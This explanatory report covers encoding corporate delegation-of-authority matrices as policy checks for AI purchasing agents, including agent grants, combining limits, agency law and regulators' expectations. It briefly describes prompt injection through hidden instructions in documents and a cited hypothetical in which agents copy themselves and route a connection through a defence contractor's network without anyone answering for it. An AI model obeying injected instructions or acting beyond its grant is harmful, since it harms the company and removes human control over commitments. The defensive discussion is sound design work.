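# Encoding corporate delegation-of-authority matrices as access policies for AI agents

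## What a delegation-of-authority matrix is and what it means for an AI agent to check one

A delegation-of-authority matrix is a table in which a company records which position may approve or sign what, and up to what amount. It covers decisions such as buying equipment, hiring a manager or borrowing money. The authority belongs to the position, such as finance director, rather than to the person who holds it. Companies wrote these tables for people to follow. Many now also run AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that act through other software. An agent may place an order, release a payment or accept a supplier's terms of sale. If the matrix sets what a finance director may spend, it seems natural to have software check an agent's actions against the same table before they take effect.

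### Why companies keep a matrix

A company can act only through people, and a delegation-of-authority matrix shows which of them can commit it to anything, since most employees cannot. Casey Harris writes in an article for the Association of Corporate Counsel, a professional body for in-house lawyers, that without a matrix, employees act outside their authority and expose the company to legal claims, and departments deal with outside law firms without the in-house lawyers knowing. Harris admits that introducing a matrix can be hard in a company that has never had such limits.

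The authority in the table starts with the board of directors. *You Signed What?!* (Peterson and Wallis, 2023), a training pack for university lawyers, includes a sample company policy that shows how the board delegates it. Under statute and the company's by-laws, the board may enter into any contract. It passes part of that power to the chief executive, often up to a stated value. The chief financial officer, the chief operating officer and the general counsel receive authority over their own fields, and vice presidents over their own areas. Nobody can pass on more authority than they hold. Each delegation goes to a position, not a named individual, so the authority stays with the post when the person leaves. The sample policy reserves some decisions for the board, including amending the by-laws and dissolving the company, and lists mergers, new securities and borrowing as optional additions.

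### The columns of a real register

Companies seldom publish their matrices, but the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, publishes its own, which has the same form as a company's. The university's *Policy 13* (October 28, 2025) contains the general rules, and the accompanying register, *Signing Authority and Approval Policy*, contains the tables. A typical table has columns for the category of contract, the amount, the office with signing authority, any additional approval, and further guidelines, which are mostly conditions. The rows below cover general spending outside research.

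| Amount | Who signs | Additional approval | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | An approved delegate who answers to the department's senior financial managers | None | Expense rules, and tender rules where they apply |
| Over $50,000, up to $100,000 | The head of the faculty or department, and the Manager of Procurement Operations or the Contract Specialist | None | Tender and expense rules |
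| Over $100,000, up to $200,000 | The head of the faculty or department, and the Director, Procure-to-Pay | Chief Information Officer, for IT projects | Tender and expense rules |
| Over $200,000, up to $2 million | The Vice-President, Administration & Finance, or the Chief Financial Officer | Chief Information Officer, for IT projects | Written summary of the business case |
| Over $10 million | The President or the Provost, and one of the two finance officers in the row above | Board of Governors, or its executive committee between meetings | Written summary of the business case |

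For amounts between $2 million and $10 million, the same pairs of officers sign as in the last row, but without the full board's approval. Construction projects above $5 million also need approval from a board committee.

Finding the right row requires knowing a contract's total value and its category, not just the price on an invoice. Waterloo counts the value over the whole term, including any options to extend, so a software subscription at $40,000 a year for three years is a $120,000 contract. It belongs in the third row, and because it is an IT project, the Chief Information Officer must approve it too. For $80,000 of ordinary supplies, a department head and a procurement officer both have to sign, but the Director of Food Services can sign alone for $80,000 of food because Waterloo gives that department its own rows.

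A company's matrix may be laid out differently. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Delegation of Authority* is a form that a real group of companies used, with the names removed. It lists activities and amounts down the side and offices across the top. A letter in each cell gives the office's role: R for requests, C for confirms, A for approves and I for only receives notice. For general goods and services, a department head approves purchases of $5,000 or less. Up to $49,999, the department head requests and the subsidiary's chief executive approves. From $50,000, the head of the holding company approves after three other officers have confirmed, and above $100,000 the board receives notice. Another column names the paperwork, such as a purchase order. The form records the same information that Waterloo does: a category, an amount band, an approving office, often a second office, and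 conditions.

### Approval, signature and access

A manager who approves a purchase authorizes the organization to spend the money, which is different from binding it to the supplier. Stanford University's *Signature and Financial Approval Authority* policy separates the two powers. Financial approval authority lets a manager commit funds within an area of responsibility, while signature authority lets someone enter into an agreement on the university's behalf. A manager with only financial approval authority may buy off-the-shelf goods for up to $25,000 if the purchase needs no signed agreement. Beyond that, the procurement office normally does the contracting, however high the manager's spending limit.

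Stanford also applies its signing policy to "click-through" terms on websites, which it warns can be legally binding. An agent that ticks "accept" while ordering software may therefore be exercising signing authority, even if no one involved thought of the task as signing a contract.

Organizations connect the power to approve and the power to sign in different ways. The *Contract approval and signatory authority policy* (2025) of W3C, the web standards body, covers only signatures that bind W3C to outsiders, not internal approvals. Under Dartmouth College's *Signature Authority Policy*, the signer must first make sure that any required internal approval exists. Waterloo gives both powers to the office in the signing column unless the register states otherwise, and lists any extra approvals separately. Anyone turning such a table into rules has to know which convention it follows, because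 the same entry, "Chief Financial Officer, up to $2 million", could confer either power or both.

Paying is a further step, which the Waterloo register covers in a separate table. Any one of eight finance officers may authorize a payment of up to $500,000, and two must authorize anything larger. In either case, the expense needs its own approval first. Dartmouth also bars the person who approved an invoice from releasing the wire transfer for it. This is separation of duties, the rule that no one person or agent may complete every step of a transaction.

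None of these powers comes with access to the system. An employee may be able to log in to the payment software without being entitled to pay anyone. Under Procter & Gamble's *System Access Policy*, people should have enough access to do their jobs but not enough to exceed their authority. Some finance systems come close to this. According to Stanford University's *Financial Transaction Approval* guide, every employee can open the list of transactions awaiting approval, but the list is blank for anyone who is not an authorized approver. If three people at the same level may approve up to $10,000, $25,000 and $100,000, the software sends a $12,000 transaction to the one with the $25,000 limit. Ordinary software therefore already enforces at least one column of a matrix, the amount.

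When software lets staff do more than they are authorized to do, an organization relies on them to know their limits and keep to them. That safeguard is weaker with agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps, and permission for one route to the goal may not cover another. The tools available to the agent show only what it can do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns against inferring authority from the fact that an operation is technically available, adds that the danger grows with the generality of the interface, and proposes limits that machines can enforce.

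### One action through the check

Suppose a company has adopted Waterloo's spending rows, and a department head has authorized a purchasing agent to order laboratory equipment for up to $50,000 until the end of the year. This authorization is an agent grant, meaning limited authority that an office-holder passes to an AI agent, with its purposes, limits and end date. (Whether the department head may make such a grant is a separate problem.) The agent compares suppliers and chooses a centrifuge at $62,000. It then produces a tool call, a message in a fixed format that would make another program do something, in this case create a purchase order, which at this stage is only a proposal.

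The call first goes to an enforcement point, which every action must pass through before it reaches the purchasing system. The enforcement point turns the call into a structured request that lists the agent, the department head it acts for, the type of action, the spending category, the amount, the supplier and any approvals already on file. It sends this request to a policy engine, software that checks the request against a set of rules and returns "allow" or "deny". The amount falls in the second row of the table, where the department head and a procurement officer must both approve. Neither has approved this order, so the engine returns "deny".

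Because someone can give the missing approvals, the enforcement point responds to the denial by sending the proposed order to the two offices. If both approve, it resubmits the request with their approvals attached, the engine returns "allow", and the purchasing system creates the order. A $30,000 centrifuge would have gone through at once under the grant. If the agent had proposed to sign a loan agreement, the enforcement point would have refused without escalating, because the grant does not cover loans. Waterloo also forbids delegating signing authority over debt unless the register provides for it.

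*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes the same pattern in general terms, using a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that satisfy every condition of the delegation. The agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and must escalate or abstain outside it. This is attractive because people approve a rule once instead of every order, which is how institutions already delegate to their staff.

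An agent should check the matrix before it acts. In a purchase, for example, a supplier who has received an order may already have a contract. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, treats a check that comes only after the agent has produced its response as too late. It also applies policy to the agent's choice of tool and to the details of the call.

### Where the methods come from

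Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, which are then assigned to people or agents. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed it in *Role-Based Access Controls* for companies and civilian agencies. The method then considered suitable for such organizations let users pass their access on to others at their discretion. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that the organization, not the user, owns the files and programs, so they tied permissions to jobs, such as bank teller or loan officer. In their notation, `exec(s, t)` implies `t ∈ TA(AR(s))`, meaning that a user *s* can execute a transaction *t* only if *t* is among the transactions authorized (TA) for the user's active role (AR). Roles fit the matrix's column of offices well. The paper's standard example of separation of duties is a payment that one person initiates and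 another authorizes. Amounts fit less well, because a $40,000 order and a $400,000 order are the same transaction unless someone creates a separate role or transaction for each band. However, the rule leaves room for further conditions, because it states only a necessary condition for executing a transaction.

Attribute-based access control supplies such conditions by computing permission at the time of the request. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it as using attributes of the person or program asking, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding circumstances. The trade publication Route Fifty (2013) traces the first outline of the scheme to XACML, a language for access rules that the standards consortium OASIS issued in 2003. Products appeared before there was a settled definition, and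 according to a NIST bulletin (2014), users could not properly judge the benefits and difficulties. A company can treat the category, amount, department and approver's office in its matrix as attributes, so it can keep its roles and add the thresholds on top.

Policy as code means writing rules in a formal language that software can evaluate, test and keep under version control. XACML was an early language of this sort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example for agents in Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent. The policy denies requests by default. It checks, among other things, whether the delegation has a named principal behind it, whether it is still in date, whether it covers this tool and class of action, and how much the agent may spend. The code looks up the limit for each class of action in a separate table of thresholds, so finance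 staff could raise a limit without changing the logic, much as they would change a figure in the matrix.

### Which parts of a matrix survive

Companies have a good practical reason to start from rules they already have. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that listing every operation an agent might perform is infeasible, and recommends reusing existing authorization policies instead of writing new ones for agents. A board-approved matrix seems an obvious candidate, although *CAGE-1* cautions that companies' policies are not always in a form that AI systems can execute. Software can compare an amount with a limit or count signatures, but it is much less clear how it would apply Waterloo's requirement that a delegate have the "knowledge, experience, and judgment" for the task. *Toward a Science of Intent* allows for such cases with a second, probabilistic version of its envelope, which covers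 conditions that a system has to infer from ordinary language or from a model's own judgment and requires more certainty as the stakes rise. A finance director may reasonably doubt whether "probably authorized" is good enough for a contract. The question is which parts of a matrix keep their meaning as rules that software checks before an agent acts, and which parts still need a person to decide.

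## Deciding whose authority the agent exercises

Before a policy engine can compare a $62,000 order with a limit, someone has to decide whose limit applies. The purchasing agent in the example above worked under a grant from a department head. The company could instead have let it use an employee's login, with all of that employee's authority, or given it its own position and row in the matrix, like the finance director's. The choice determines how much the agent can spend, who answers for a bad order and what happens when people change jobs.

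### A borrowed login, an agent grant or an office

Letting the agent use an employee's login takes the least work. The employee signs in, the agent uses the session, and the purchasing system applies the employee's existing limits. Nobody needs to amend the matrix. This may be good enough if the agent only fills in order forms while the employee watches.

An agent that uses an employee's login can do everything the employee can, whatever the task. A finance director who asks an agent to renew a software licence may also be handing over the ability to release payments or change a supplier's bank details. *Overlaying Governance* describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the agent reads (prompt injection), and attributes the resulting damage to overly broad authority. Shared logins also make the logs less reliable, because an order placed under the director's login could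 have come from the director or the agent. If one agent requests a purchase under an assistant's login and approves it under the director's, the log shows a proper separation of duties between two people, even though the agent took both steps.

For these reasons, *Overlaying Governance* requires an agent to have its own identity, never to impersonate a user, and to act only when a user has delegated something to it. An agent grant meets these requirements. It can cover one kind of purchase for three months, it names the office-holder who answers for it, and the office-holder can withdraw it without losing any of their own access. However, the office-holder may have no right to pass the authority on, and someone has to write the grants and keep them up to date. A busy director may simply write "all purchasing, up to my limit", which is as broad as lending the login, although the log would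 show which orders came from the agent.

Giving the agent its own office in the matrix suits work that no employee starts, such as reordering stock overnight. The agent's authority does not lapse when a director leaves, and anyone who can read the matrix can find its limit. But the office has no holder who can answer for it. Under the policy of OIST, a research university in Okinawa, employees who exceed their authority may face discipline, up to losing their jobs, but no comparable penalty works on a program.

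It may also be unclear how many agents hold an office. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household agent that makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents to speed up a slow internet connection. Together, the agents route the connection through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI calls, some of them no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorized the routing. A company whose purchasing office runs as several copies of an agent has a milder form of this problem, because each copy might spend up to the limit. At the top of the company, the law may not allow an agent to hold office at all. Arbel and colleagues cite Delaware's requirement that company directors be natural persons.

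A company can close the gap in responsibility by naming a human owner for the agent's office. But an owner who answers for the agent, sets its limits and can withdraw them has in effect issued an agent grant.

### Policies written for employees

Many companies that prefer an agent grant will find that their own policy forbids it. At OIST, a delegate must be a current employee, have some responsibility for the activity, know the university's rules and report to the official who delegates. An agent might meet the knowledge requirement, and the official could certainly control it, but it is not an employee. Delegates below the rank of vice president also need consent from the official who gave them their authority before passing any of it on. A department head who wanted to delegate to an agent would therefore need both that consent and an exception to the employment rule.

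OIST also bars delegation to anyone with a conflict of interest related to the authority. The drafters presumably had people in mind, but the clause might also apply to a software company's agent that chooses between that company's products and a rival's.

Other institutions place tighter limits on sub-delegation, which means passing on authority that was itself delegated. Fairleigh Dickinson University's *Delegation of Authority Letter* (2022) is a form that lets an official authorize another person to sign contracts. It has blanks for the maximum amount, the subject of the contracts and the starting date. It prohibits any sub-delegation, so a manager who holds such a letter could not authorize an AI agent to sign even a $50 contract. The official who issued the letter might try to authorize the agent directly, but the form requires the delegate to sign and agree. If the issuing official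 is subordinate to the one responsible under the university's policy, the senior official must also approve.

The company HomeWise Health extends a position's authority to "any employee acting in that position", which excludes a program from holding the position. Temporary delegations need written approval from one of the company's principals.

None of these rules would apply to an agent using an employee's login, because on paper the employee has only used a program and hasn't delegated anything. The policies therefore hinder the two arrangements that make the agent visible while allowing the one that hides it.

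A company could plausibly argue that an agent grant is a tool setting rather than a delegation if the program only reorders the same printer paper at a fixed price. The argument is much less plausible for an agent that chooses the supplier and accepts the terms, because Waterloo wants delegates with knowledge, experience and judgment to make such choices.

It would be safer to amend the policy to recognize agent grants explicitly, list the offices that may issue them and keep the issuing office-holder accountable. Much of OIST's existing procedure would carry over. Its officials must put delegations in writing (apart from annual budgets, which take effect through the finance system), send copies to the Secretary General and the General Counsel, and review them at least once a year. They also remain accountable for whatever they sub-delegate. A yearly review seems too infrequent for an agent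 that can place a thousand orders in that time, so an agent grant should probably expire much sooner.

### Combining the limits

Once a valid grant exists, an order has to satisfy several sources of rules at once. The agent may take an action only if the office could take it, the grant covers it and no company-wide prohibition excludes it. In set notation:

`E = O ∩ G ∩ C`

Here *O* is the set of actions open to the office, *G* the set that the grant covers, and *C* the set that the company's general prohibitions do not exclude. The agent's effective authority, *E*, consists of the actions in all three sets. Where the office, the grant and the prohibitions each set a maximum amount, the lowest applies.

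Suppose a finance director may approve any purchase up to $250,000. The director authorizes an agent to buy laboratory and IT equipment for up to $40,000 an order until December 31. The company also forbids agents from making commitments longer than twelve months.

| Proposed commitment | Office | Grant | Company rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge, $30,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
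| Centrifuge, $62,000 | Yes | No, above $40,000 | Yes | Deny |
| Advertising, $30,000 | Yes | No, wrong category | Yes | Deny |
| Three-year laptop lease, $36,000 in total | Yes | Yes | No, longer than twelve months | Deny |
| Centrifuge, $30,000, after the board cuts the director's limit to $25,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Deny |

If the engine used the union, it would allow any action that at least one source permits, so all five would go through. The last row also shows why the engine should compute the intersection at each request. When the board cuts the director's limit, the agent's limit falls with it, even if nobody edits the grant. If the board raised the director's limit to $500,000, the agent's limit would still be $40,000.

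A denial under this rule applies to the agent acting alone. The director can still approve the $62,000 centrifuge, and can sign the laptop lease in person, since the company's rule restricts only agents.

*Overlaying Governance* combines the rules in the same way. It adds a check on the agent to the organization's existing check, and both must allow the action.

Taking the union of an agent's grants is an easy mistake because ordinary access systems often add permissions together. An employee who belongs to two project groups can usually open both groups' files. Suppose an agent holds one grant from the head of purchasing to place orders and another from the finance director to release payments. Each grant may be valid, but if the engine combines them, the agent can both order goods and pay for them. The engine should tie each action to a single grant, test it against that grant alone, and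 also check separation of duties across the whole transaction. Nor should it combine two $40,000 grants from different directors to authorize an $80,000 order.

Required approvals, by contrast, accumulate. If the matrix requires the Chief Information Officer's approval for IT projects and the grant requires the finance director's approval for new suppliers, an IT project with a new supplier needs both.

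An agent may also pass part of its task to another agent, and the intersection then gains another term:

`E = O ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ C`

If the purchasing agent gives a second agent authority to buy consumables for up to $10,000, the second agent's limit is $10,000, the lowest of $250,000, $40,000 and $10,000. If a faulty message sets that last figure to $60,000, the limit is $40,000. Authority can shrink but not grow along the chain, a property that *Overlaying Governance* calls attenuation.

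The intersection does not show whether each delegation was allowed. Under the FDU letter, a manager with a $100,000 limit breaks the rule by granting an agent even $5,000. For every link in the chain, the engine must separately check whether the person or agent granting the authority had the right to pass it on and whether any required consent is on file.

### The office and the person in it

Because the matrix gives authority to offices and a login identifies a person, the access check needs a record of who holds which office at the time of the request. This record is normally the staff directory.

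If the company dismisses its finance director on Monday and the IT department disables the login on Wednesday, an agent that uses the login keeps the director's full authority for two days. If the engine instead looks up the current holder of the office, the authority ends as soon as someone updates the directory, even if the login still works. The directory must record offices as well as employment, because a dismissed director may remain an employee through three months' notice, and OIST's policy voids delegations only on "the last date of employment".

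OIST's clause also does not specify whose employment it means. If it means the delegate's, it would never end an agent's authority, because an agent has no employment to end. The FDU letter remains in force until the delegating official revises or revokes it, which is little help once that official has left. Suspending a dismissed director's grants to agents until the next director confirms them seems wiser than letting them continue, though continuing them would also be reasonable because the authority belongs to the office. Confirmation takes a few minutes, while a grant left running reflects the choices of someone the company no longer trusts. Suspension may stop routine payments such as rent, so the company needs an acting director quickly.

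When a deputy covers for a director on leave, HomeWise Health's rule works well for people because it extends the authority to any employee acting in the position. For software to apply the rule, the directory needs an entry that lists the deputy, the office, the first and last days, and the written approval if the policy requires one. The deputy can then instruct the director's agent within the existing grant until the director returns.

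The deputy's identity still matters, however. If the deputy requested a $60,000 order last week as a department manager, they should not approve it this week as acting finance director. An engine that compares only offices would find two different ones and allow the approval, so it must compare the people as well.

The hardest case socially, though not technically, is a chief executive who orders a payment above their own limit. Suppose the chief executive may approve up to $2 million and tells the agent to pay a landlord $3 million today. The matrix limits the chief executive too, so the engine denies the payment and sends it to the board. HomeWise Health's policy likewise requires approval from a higher level when the total exceeds a delegate's limit. At OIST, the President sets the spending thresholds and might be able to raise one, but that would be a rule change with its own controls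 and should not be made through a message to an agent.

If the payment is only $100,000, the chief executive has enough authority but the agent does not, because its grant from the finance director is limited to $40,000. The chief executive's instruction does not raise that limit. The chief executive can approve the payment through the normal approval system if the matrix gives the chief executive that kind of approval. Waterloo's payment table, for example, names eight finance officers, and an order from anyone else, however senior, would not release the money.

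An emergency may leave no time for any of this. HomeWise Health lets each principal give key roles standing authority for emergency purchases, which applies only when events prevent operations outside weekday hours and the usual approver is unavailable. Software could check the clock and perhaps the approver's availability, but it would be harder to verify that events "prevent operations".

### What developers tell their models about authority

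AI developers publish guidelines on whose instructions their models should follow, and a company might hope that these would cover some of what its delegation-of-authority matrix specifies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) divides those who instruct Claude into Anthropic, operators (the companies or individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Claude should treat an operator's messages like those of a relatively trusted employer, and a user's like those of a relatively trusted adult member of the public, unless it has reason to do otherwise. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation.

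When a company runs its own purchasing agent, the company is the operator, and the finance director and a summer intern are both users. The operator can tell the model to trust some users more, but by default the guidelines do not distinguish between users by their authority within the company, as the matrix does.

Some of the guidelines resemble rules of delegation. An operator can give users more latitude, but never more than the operator has. If a user's message contains text that supposedly comes from the operator, the model should give it only the trust due to a user unless something verifies it. An unverified line such as "the board has approved this payment" should therefore carry little weight, but the model can follow "ask me before you pay" because a request for more caution needs less proof. The model should also treat instructions inside a shared email as information, not commands,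 which would help against a forged message from the chief executive. When one Claude agent directs others, it acts as their operator or user and treats what they send back as information rather than as instructions.

Anthropic's guidance for Claude and a delegation matrix can lead to different decisions about an ordinary but unauthorized payment. Anthropic wants Claude to follow an operator's unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, with less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm rises. A $300,000 payment to a known supplier nearly always has a plausible business reason. Under the matrix, the payment is allowed only if the relevant office may approve $300,000, however good the reason. When instructions are ambiguous, Anthropic directs Claude towards what the operator would most plausibly want, whereas a matrix check would pause the action and refer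 it to a person.

OpenAI's approach has the same limitation. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority, and the higher level prevails in a conflict. In the October 2025 version of the specification, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. Its examples of harmful instructions involve self-harm and violence, which are very different from buying a centrifuge without a second signature.

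A company can put its matrix in the operator's or developer's instructions, and a model that follows either set of guidelines should then try to comply with it. This would save time because the agent would propose fewer orders that the engine has to deny. But compliance would still depend on the model's training and on what people in the conversation claim about their jobs. *Overlaying Governance* argues for fixed policy checks because rules in a prompt cannot reliably stop prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools.

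### When an order over the limit still binds the company

Everything so far concerns authority inside the company. A supplier usually cannot see the matrix and is not always legally expected to ask about it.

Agency law, which governs acting on someone else's behalf, distinguishes actual from apparent authority. Actual authority comes from what the company has communicated to the person who acts for it, so the matrix and any delegation letter help define it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 statement of US law, apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the company and that belief can be traced to the company's own conduct.

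Suppose a supplier has received thirty orders from the purchasing agent and the company has paid for all of them. Some were for $60,000, above the agent's $40,000 limit, because the finance director approved them in a system that the supplier never sees. Then a software fault lets a $90,000 order through without approval. The supplier has no reason to suspect a limit, so the company will probably have to honour the order. If the company had told the supplier about the limit in writing, the supplier could hardly claim a reasonable belief that the agent had authority to place the order. An implausible order, such as $4 million of printer paper, ought to raise doubts even without a warning. The dismissed finance director can bind the company in the same way until suppliers have reason to know about the dismissal.

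Section 40 of the UK Companies Act 2006 also protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. It treats the directors' power to bind the company, or to authorize others to do so, as free of limits in the company's constitution, and the outsider has no duty to ask about such limits. For lower-level limits in an internal matrix, the general rules on apparent authority usually matter more.

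The commentary to the Restatement treats a computer program, which would include an AI agent, as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. US statutes on electronic contracts use the term "electronic agent" to mean an automated tool. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, such tools can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind. A company is therefore unlikely to avoid a contract solely by objecting that no human saw the order.

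Treating the agent as an instrument may expose the company to more liability than using a human employee would. A purchasing clerk cannot create apparent authority by claiming to have it, because the supplier's belief must come from something the company did. But if the agent is the company's instrument, its message that it "may order up to $1 million" looks much like a statement by the company itself. Courts may reject this argument, but relying on that would be risky.

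The Singapore Court of Appeal considered automated contracts in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The trading platform had reversed the trades, and the court held that this breached its contract. The court looked at what the programmer knew to decide whether the trades were void for mistake. That test works for a program that always does the same thing with the same inputs, but it is harder to apply to a language-model agent, which may accept terms that no programmer considered. *Payments in 2026*, an overview by the law firm Linklaters, still lists authority to bind among the legal questions that payment companies face with AI agents.

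After a bad order, the matrix may give the company grounds to discipline an employee or complain to a software vendor, but it often gives no defence against the supplier.

### What regulators expect

Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to companies that use agents. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. In the US, Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that liability under consumer protection law extends to the actions of autonomous agents, although criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

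The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives more detail in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), its November 24 guidance for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agents in financial services. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, including under stress. *AI Agent Governance*, a commentary by the software vendor Policy Authority, quotes the guidance as requiring senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks and to make sure escalation arrangements are appropriate.

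When a bank delegates some of its officers' authority to an agent, the guidance points towards giving the agent its own grant, with a named office-holder. If the agent used an officer's login instead, it would be hard to show how much autonomy the agent had. However, the FCA's expectations do not require banks to encode their delegation-of-authority matrices.

The guidance also covers agents on the other side of a transaction. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a digital wallet it controls, and what liabilities they would take on by accepting.

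Technology companies may need the FCA's permission to operate, even if they call themselves technology providers. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts to act, for example by moving money or arranging a loan.

Much of this concerns agents that act for consumers, as does much of the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement that the FCA issued in October with three other UK regulators. Buying a centrifuge through an agent does not bring a manufacturer under financial regulation. But the manufacturer's bank may now want to know whether the payment instruction came from an agent and what that agent is allowed to do, and the bank currently has no standard place to look this up.

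### A public register of agents' authority

A public register could give banks and suppliers such a place. Arbel and colleagues propose one as part of a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Every action would need a secure digital certificate identifying the A-corp, and the law would not treat an action without one as the A-corp's. The AI system in charge could give its subordinates narrower permissions. The proposal includes a registry and detailed public permissions, and Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

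An ordinary company could adopt the idea without becoming an A-corp. It might publish an entry stating that its purchasing agent may order laboratory equipment for up to $40,000 until December 31. A supplier who received the $90,000 order could look up the entry and refuse. The register would narrow the gap between actual and apparent authority, because suppliers could see a limit that is now known only inside the company.

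The register entry would also show the limit to people who should not see it. A supplier who would have quoted $34,000 for a centrifuge might quote $39,500, and a fraudster would know how large a fake invoice could be without a human reviewing it. The entry would leave out facts that change with each order, such as how much of the monthly budget remains or whether the Chief Information Officer has approved the purchase. If the company cut the limit at 9 a.m. but the register did not update until noon, someone would have to bear the loss on an order placed under the old limit at 10 a.m.

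A register of agents' limits protects the company only if outsiders have to consult it. English law once presumed that anyone dealing with a company knew the contents of its registered constitution, even if they had not read it. The courts softened that rule in *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856), which let outsiders assume that a company had followed its internal procedures, and legislation later removed most of what remained. Requiring suppliers to read a register would bring back some of the old burden. Software could now do the reading, but a small supplier may not have it.

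Germany's commercial register is a working register of authority, but it is much simpler than one for AI agents would be. It lists the people who hold *Prokura*, a broad power, defined by law, to act for a business. A company may tell a holder not to spend more than €50,000, but that limit has no effect against outsiders. A supplier therefore only needs to know whether the person holds this power and whether they must exercise it jointly with someone else. A register for AI agents would have to publish the kind of individual limits that German law deliberately spares suppliers from checking.

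Certificates for single actions avoid some of these problems. An A-corp's certificate would show that the action came from the A-corp, but its top AI manager could use the certificate for anything lawful, so the certificate alone would not enforce a matrix. A company could also issue a signed confirmation only after its own policy engine had allowed the order. The supplier would learn that this agent may buy this centrifuge at this price today, but not what the agent's limit is. A supplier might well wait for the confirmation before filling an order for a $30,000 centrifuge, but probably not for a $30 box of paper. Without the confirmation, who pays would still depend on the ordinary law of apparent authority.

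## Turning a table written for people into unambiguous rules

A policy engine can combine an office's limits with an agent's grant only if the matrix gives the office definite limits, and many matrices do not. Employees fill in the missing parts from custom or common sense, or they ask someone. An engine can do none of this, so its answer depends on how the programmer happened to read the table. The company should therefore clean the table before anyone writes code, in six steps:

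1. List every action the agent can take.
2. Map each action to one row of the matrix.
3. Fix the units, above all what counts as the amount.
4. Close the gaps, where no row applies.
5. Settle the overlaps, where several rows apply.
6. Name the source of every fact that a rule needs.

### Starting from what the agent can do

The list of actions should come from the agent's tools, because most rows of a matrix concern things the agent cannot do, and some tools have no obvious row. A purchasing agent might search catalogues, request quotations, email suppliers, create and amend orders, and accept terms of sale. Searching commits the company to nothing and needs no row, but an email to a supplier may count as a commitment. Emily Carr University's *Expenditure and Contract Signing Authority Policy* (2026) counts letters of intent and memoranda of understanding as contracts, whether or not they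 are legally binding. Under Kwantlen Polytechnic University's *Signing and Spending Authority Procedure* (2025), a proposal that may lead to a formal contract needs the same signing authority as the contract itself. An agent that can email suppliers could make either kind of commitment without using the purchasing system, so its email tool needs a row too, or a person must approve any message that does more than ask for prices.

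Finding the right row may require facts that the tool's inputs don't include. In Trinity University's *Contracts Signature Authority Table*, the contract type and the division determine which of thirteen tables applies, and each table shows how much each office may sign for. A consulting agreement for the finance division falls under table 2 if it uses the university's own template and table 8 if it uses the supplier's. If a tool creates orders from only a supplier, a description and a price, its inputs don't show which table applies. The university would have to add a field for the template or exclude consulting agreements from the agent's authority.

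When a language model turns written policies into rules on an agent's tool calls, the rules often don't fit the tools. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model do this for a simulated airline and a simulated retailer, then checked the candidate rules against the tools' specifications. They found structural defects in 29 of the 79 airline candidates and 7 of the 53 retail ones. Eight of the airline candidates depended on a detail that the tool's calls do not contain. In the retail set, a rule that customers must authenticate first also blocked the lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have succeeded. A stronger model made some of the same kinds of mistake. A rule from a delegation matrix can fail in the same way. If "no action without the director's approval" covers the tool that asks the director for approval, the agent can never get approval and so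 can do nothing.

### Gaps and overlaps in a published matrix

New West End Company is a company limited by guarantee that acts for business improvement districts, which local businesses vote for and fund (*Governance, The Company*). Its *Financial Approval Matrix* is short and looks easy to encode. The rows for purchase orders and invoices are shown below. HOF presumably means Head of Finance.

| Value | No signed contract | Signed contract in place |
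|---|---|---|
| Over £100,000 | CEO / HOF and Board Approval | CEO & HOF |
| £50,000 to £100,000 | CEO and HOF | CEO or HOF |
| £25,000 to £50,000 | CEO or HOF | No entry |
| £5,000 to £25,000 | Director, Associate Director or Head of Finance | The same offices, but listed as "Under £25,000" |
| Under £5,000 | Budget Holder Managers | Budget Holder Managers |

The entry is missing from the matrix itself. Copying text from a PDF can easily misalign columns, but these columns still line up. The signed-contract row has four values and four approvers, and the only blank line among the values sits beside an approver entry that runs over two lines.

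An employee and a policy engine would handle the matrix's defects quite differently.

| Case | What a person would probably do | What a policy engine would do |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 order under a signed contract, which has no row | Take it to the Head of Finance | Deny it, whoever has approved it |
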